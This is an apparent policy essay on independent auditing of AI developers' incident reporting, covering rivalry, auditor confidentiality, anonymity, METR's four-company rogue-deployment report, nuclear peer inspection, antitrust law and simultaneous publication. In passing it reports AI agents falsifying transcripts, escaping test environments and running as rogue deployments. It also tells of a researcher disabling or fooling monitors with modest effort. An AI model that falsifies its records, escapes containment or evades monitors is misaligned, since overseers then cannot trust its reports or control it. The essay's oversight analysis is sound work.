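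Regulators can suspend a company's operating permit as well as fine it, though AI developers have no comparable permit. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, paid the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million after leaving the dragging of a pedestrian out of its early crash reports. California did Cruise far more damage by suspending its driverless permits about three weeks after the crash, partly because officials believed it had misrepresented safety information. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing the increasingly competitive market among its reasons.

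An incident can also delay a developer's work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. A rival that kept a similar incident quiet could have continued training.

Rivalry sometimes makes companies more open. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to search its own records, and ITPro credits the attack with a wave of admissions across the industry. Once two companies have admitted to such incidents, customers may reasonably ask whether a third that has disclosed nothing has looked for them. OpenAI also promised to embed evaluators after Anthropic did, though it then fell short of that promise. Companies can easily compete on promises because everyone can see them, but few customers will ever know how carefully a developer reviewed its closed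 cases.

### Auditors who work for several rivals

Developers worry that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to another. According to Reuters, measures discussed in October included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

The worry that an evaluator might pass a developer's secrets to a rival is legitimate but easy to exaggerate. Reuters cited no case of this happening. A developer's own engineers know far more than an evaluator does, and California law voids most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor.

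A developer's employee who watches an evaluator can stop them from copying files, but also learns which logs they open and who asks to speak to the evaluator. CNA reports that METR proposed private staff interviews in October. Those interviews would not be private with an observer in the room. A developer could get most of the same protection by controlling what leaves the building, as OpenAI did in the summer pilot.

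A ban on working at two developers at once would be more disruptive if it covered whole organisations rather than individuals. METR has had six employees inside Anthropic since October and agreed an assessment with OpenAI in November. A ban on individuals would let METR send different people to each company. If the ban covered all of METR, one of the two developers would have to choose another evaluator from what CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) calls "a handful of small third-party groups". Neither version would do much to stop evaluators from carrying what they learned at one developer to a rival, since they could finish at one in March and start at the next in April.

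Strict exclusivity would also make companies harder to compare. Suppose one auditor finds that a developer misjudged 2% of its closed cases, and another auditor finds 4% at a competitor. The competitor may be worse, or its auditor may be stricter. An overseer could check by giving both auditors the same 100 cases to judge, invented so that no company would have to reveal anything. If one auditor called 15 of them reportable and the other 30, much of the difference between the companies would probably come from the auditors.

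However, invented cases can't replace experience. An auditor who has seen agents falsify their transcripts at one developer knows to look for it at the next.

Many evaluators already keep each client's confidential information separate from other clients'. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is. METR also logs its own mistakes and near misses. But these barriers have some of the same drawbacks as exclusivity, because a researcher working with one developer cannot freely use what a colleague has learned while working with another.

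Auditors also have information to keep from developers. *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask and colleagues, covers evaluations in which the developer and the evaluator each keep material confidential from the other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust unless evaluators have privacy. In an audit of incident reporting, a developer that knew the auditor's search terms could clean up the matching cases in advance. To prevent this, the auditor could run its searches in a sealed system that hid the terms from the developer and returned only the matching transcripts. Someone would still have to read those transcripts to decide whether the incidents were reportable, so the auditor would see less of the developer's material, but still some of it.

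A developer could acquire an auditor's knowledge of its rivals by buying the auditor. According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Audit contracts should specify what happens to a client's files if a rival buys the auditor. The simplest rule would be to delete them before the sale.

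### Why removing names protects little

Suppose an auditor examines six developers and reports that one of them, which it does not name, left its agents unmonitored for eleven weeks. When reporters call all six, four deny being the one and two decline to comment. The public now suspects two companies, one of which is innocent. If the innocent one also denies it, the other is identified. METR warns its staff about this problem, noting that merely confirming that they do *not* have access to something "reveals information by exclusion".

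Details narrow the list of candidates even faster. Two unrelated details that each fit half the candidates would leave about 118 of the 473 factories in the Gujarat experiment, and one or two of the six developers. An auditor could remove more details, but readers would then struggle to judge the incident or learn from it.

If the anonymity holds, customers who cannot tell which company was at fault may trust all six a little less. This gives the company at fault a good reason to prefer anonymity, because the other five would share the loss of trust, while a careful company gets no credit for its work.

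Auditors should name the company in findings about its reporting, while protecting the employees involved. They can still publish industry totals without names to show which kinds of incident are common. These totals should combine enough cases from enough companies that a reader can't work out one company's figures by subtracting another's.

### When rivals test, fund or accuse each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called this a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation". *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half, in which researchers tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and compared them with two of Anthropic's own. In much of the work, an AI agent placed the models in thousands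 of invented situations, such as a user asking for help planning a terrorist attack.

Some of Anthropic's findings were favourable to its rival, OpenAI. Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Each company knew that the other was about to publish too, which probably discouraged unfair criticism and may also have discouraged some fair criticism.

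As a precedent for auditing incident reports, the exercise has serious limits:

- **Public models only.** The companies tested models that were already on sale. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used an unreleased one.
- **No private reasoning.** Anthropic could not use tests that depended on reading the models' hidden reasoning, which is often the best evidence of whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule.
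- **No company records.** Each company ran its own tests through the other's public interface, with some safety filters relaxed. Neither examined the other's incident register.
- **A rival's model as judge.** Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, including its own. It usually could not see which model it was scoring, but it might still have preferred answers that resembled its own.

The companies also exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but in an audit it would let each company negotiate over the other's findings.

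Rivals could also influence an audit with money. METR says it does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, so an engineer at one developer cannot pay for an investigation of another. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit, also refuses cash from these companies and their executives. But it accepts free use of models from six of them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Accepting help from several competitors makes an auditor less likely to favour one of them, but no more willing to criticise the industry.

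Some of these rivals also own parts of one another. aicentral notes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A Microsoft employee who inspected OpenAI's incident register would be judging a competitor that their employer partly owns.

Rivals can also use incidents against each other in public. In a 12 September essay calling for the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited OpenAI's Hugging Face attack as evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate, according to Holland & Knight. This was fair comment on a very serious incident, but when executives decide what to disclose, they will expect competitors to quote it.

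An auditor should treat a rival's accusation as a lead. The rival may have excellent evidence, such as server logs showing another developer's agents trying to break in. The auditor should ask for those logs, check them against the accused developer's records, and apply the same test to the accuser.

### METR's report on four companies

METR has already assessed four competitors over the same four weeks. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored its agents.

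METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four. They could remove or anonymise information about themselves but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response.

This procedure solved some of the problems of rivalry, since no company had to disclose incidents alone and none saw the others' private reports. METR could also use incidents that the companies might not have published themselves. Its accompanying collection covers 44 incidents, drawn from public documents, private disclosures by the companies and cheating in METR's own tests (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). That count is not an estimate of how many incidents happened, because METR didn't draw a random sample or compare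 the companies' disclosures with their internal registers.

A company could also leave without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. This could bias the results badly. Suppose six companies join such a project and have 2, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 30 serious incidents, an average of 12. If the two with the most incidents leave, the public report will cover four companies with an average of 5.5. Readers who don't know that anyone left will think the industry's average is less than half what it is.

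There is no evidence that any company left METR's project, but the option to leave could have affected the report anyway. METR acknowledges that the need for good relationships shaped its design and its judgement about which redactions to resist. It sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, although customers and regulators would find them especially useful.

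METR might not have recruited four competitors for a first attempt without these concessions. It has since listed a second exercise, covering August to October 2026, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. For audits of incident reporting, the auditor should announce the participants before the work begins and report any withdrawal. Announcing only the number of participants would be weaker, because reporters could probably work out who had left.

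The report also shows how candour can expose one company more than its rivals. Anthropic had let a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks and test its monitoring of AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, though monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught these attempts almost immediately. METR published these findings without an equivalent test at the other three companies. They therefore do not show that Anthropic had the weakest monitoring, though a careless reader might conclude that.

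### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

American nuclear companies have inspected one another's plants for more than four decades. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who can see whose plants are doing badly. The industry's mutual insurer has also used the grades to help set premiums.

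Secrecy lets engineers discuss mistakes openly, but private criticism sometimes achieves little. INPO had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania before the federal regulator shut it down in March 1987, after operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked better once the regulator had closed the plant. INPO sent the owner's management a scathing letter in early 1988, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards.

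For the first two decades of peer inspection, most nuclear plants belonged to regional monopolies, so an engineer in Illinois lost nothing by helping one in Georgia. Then many states opened their electricity markets, and nearly half of the country's reactors passed to companies that competed to sell power. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety had not got worse at these reactors and had improved on some measures. This is fairly good evidence that peer inspection can still work when plants compete, although federal inspectors were also watching the plants throughout.

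AI developers compete differently from nuclear companies. Households cannot refuse power from a particular reactor, and the electricity is the same whether the plant is run well or badly. AI customers choose a developer by name, and its reputation for safety may affect their choice. An inspector from a rival AI company could also learn valuable training methods. Nuclear companies have more to lose from one another's accidents, since a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The Hugging Face attack also damaged trust in the whole AI industry, but it gave OpenAI's competitors a selling point.

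AI developers could still use confidential peer review to compare how they monitor agents and to discuss near misses. But peer review would be a poor way to check whether they report all their incidents, because the reviewers' employers would gain from exposing a rival or from agreeing to overlook each other's omissions.

### What competition law allows

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, even agreements with a good purpose. In the United States, the main concern is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing the technical details of an attack carries little legal risk. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a plan to limit output.

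The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department took a similar view of cybersecurity in a 2014 policy statement. They explained that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Companies would share technical information such as threat signatures and defences, not their prices, customers or plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends the statement as a model for AI. By the statement's reasoning, two developers could tell each other how an agent escaped from a test environment, but they should not discuss whether to postpone their next models in response.

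The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral, so companies have less official guidance than before. Neither agency has shown much enthusiasm for a special antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was sufficient and invited AI companies with concerns to meet his department.

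*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

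I think a carefully designed incident audit can work without an antitrust exemption. Each developer can give its records to the auditor without talking to its rivals. But the auditor must not pass business plans between them. If it told one developer that another would pause training after a similar incident, it could help the two coordinate without meeting. It should share the technical lesson from an incident and leave each company to decide how to respond.

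Large developers could also use audit rules to hold back smaller ones. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. In incident auditing, established developers might support an expensive yearly audit that they can afford but a start-up cannot. They might also push for a definition of an incident that applies more to rivals' products than to their own. A public body should therefore set the criteria, even if companies advise on them.

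The Frontier Model Forum already provides a channel for some of this information. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) then took part in a pilot. Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes listed in the agreement, such as fixing weaknesses or preparing for incidents. In its May 2026 paper, the Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples that an outsider could check.

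The Forum also recommends that sharing a warning should not trigger a legal duty to report it, because such a duty would make companies share less. That concern is reasonable, but an auditor should still be able to see what a developer has told its rivals. If the developer warned five competitors about an agent's escape but never entered the escape in its own incident register, the warning would be strong evidence that the register is incomplete. Legislators could protect companies from penalties for sharing a warning while letting auditors use it to find unreported incidents.

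### Publishing on the same day

If every developer had to publish its audit on the same day, none would have to disclose its problems before its rivals did. Banking has a precedent. US regulators normally keep their findings about individual banks secret, partly because bad news could start a run. But in May 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published the results of stress tests on 19 of the largest banking companies together. Ten needed about $75 billion more capital between them. No runs followed, and most of the ten raised the money privately. However, the government had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it, and AI developers would have no similar guarantee to reassure their customers.

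Same-day publication would help little if companies counted incidents differently. They would need to use the same definition of an incident, cover the same period and face equally difficult planted events. Each count would also need an estimate of how complete it is. Otherwise, same-day publication could reward the worst reporter. In the invented example, Company B looked ten times safer than Company A because it missed or hid most of its incidents.

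Customers would then have less reason to leave the more candid company, so companies would gain less by hiding incidents. If the gain from hiding an incident fell from $50 million to $5 million, the penalty needed to deter it at a 20% chance of detection would fall from $250 million to $25 million. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how AI customers respond to incident reports.

A voluntary scheme would probably leave out the companies with the most to hide. The Frontier Model Forum's pilot, for example, did not include Nvidia or SpaceX, two of the six companies that have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors. A law could require every large developer to take part and set the publication date in advance. If a developer refused to cooperate, its page should still appear on that date and list the records the developer had withheld.
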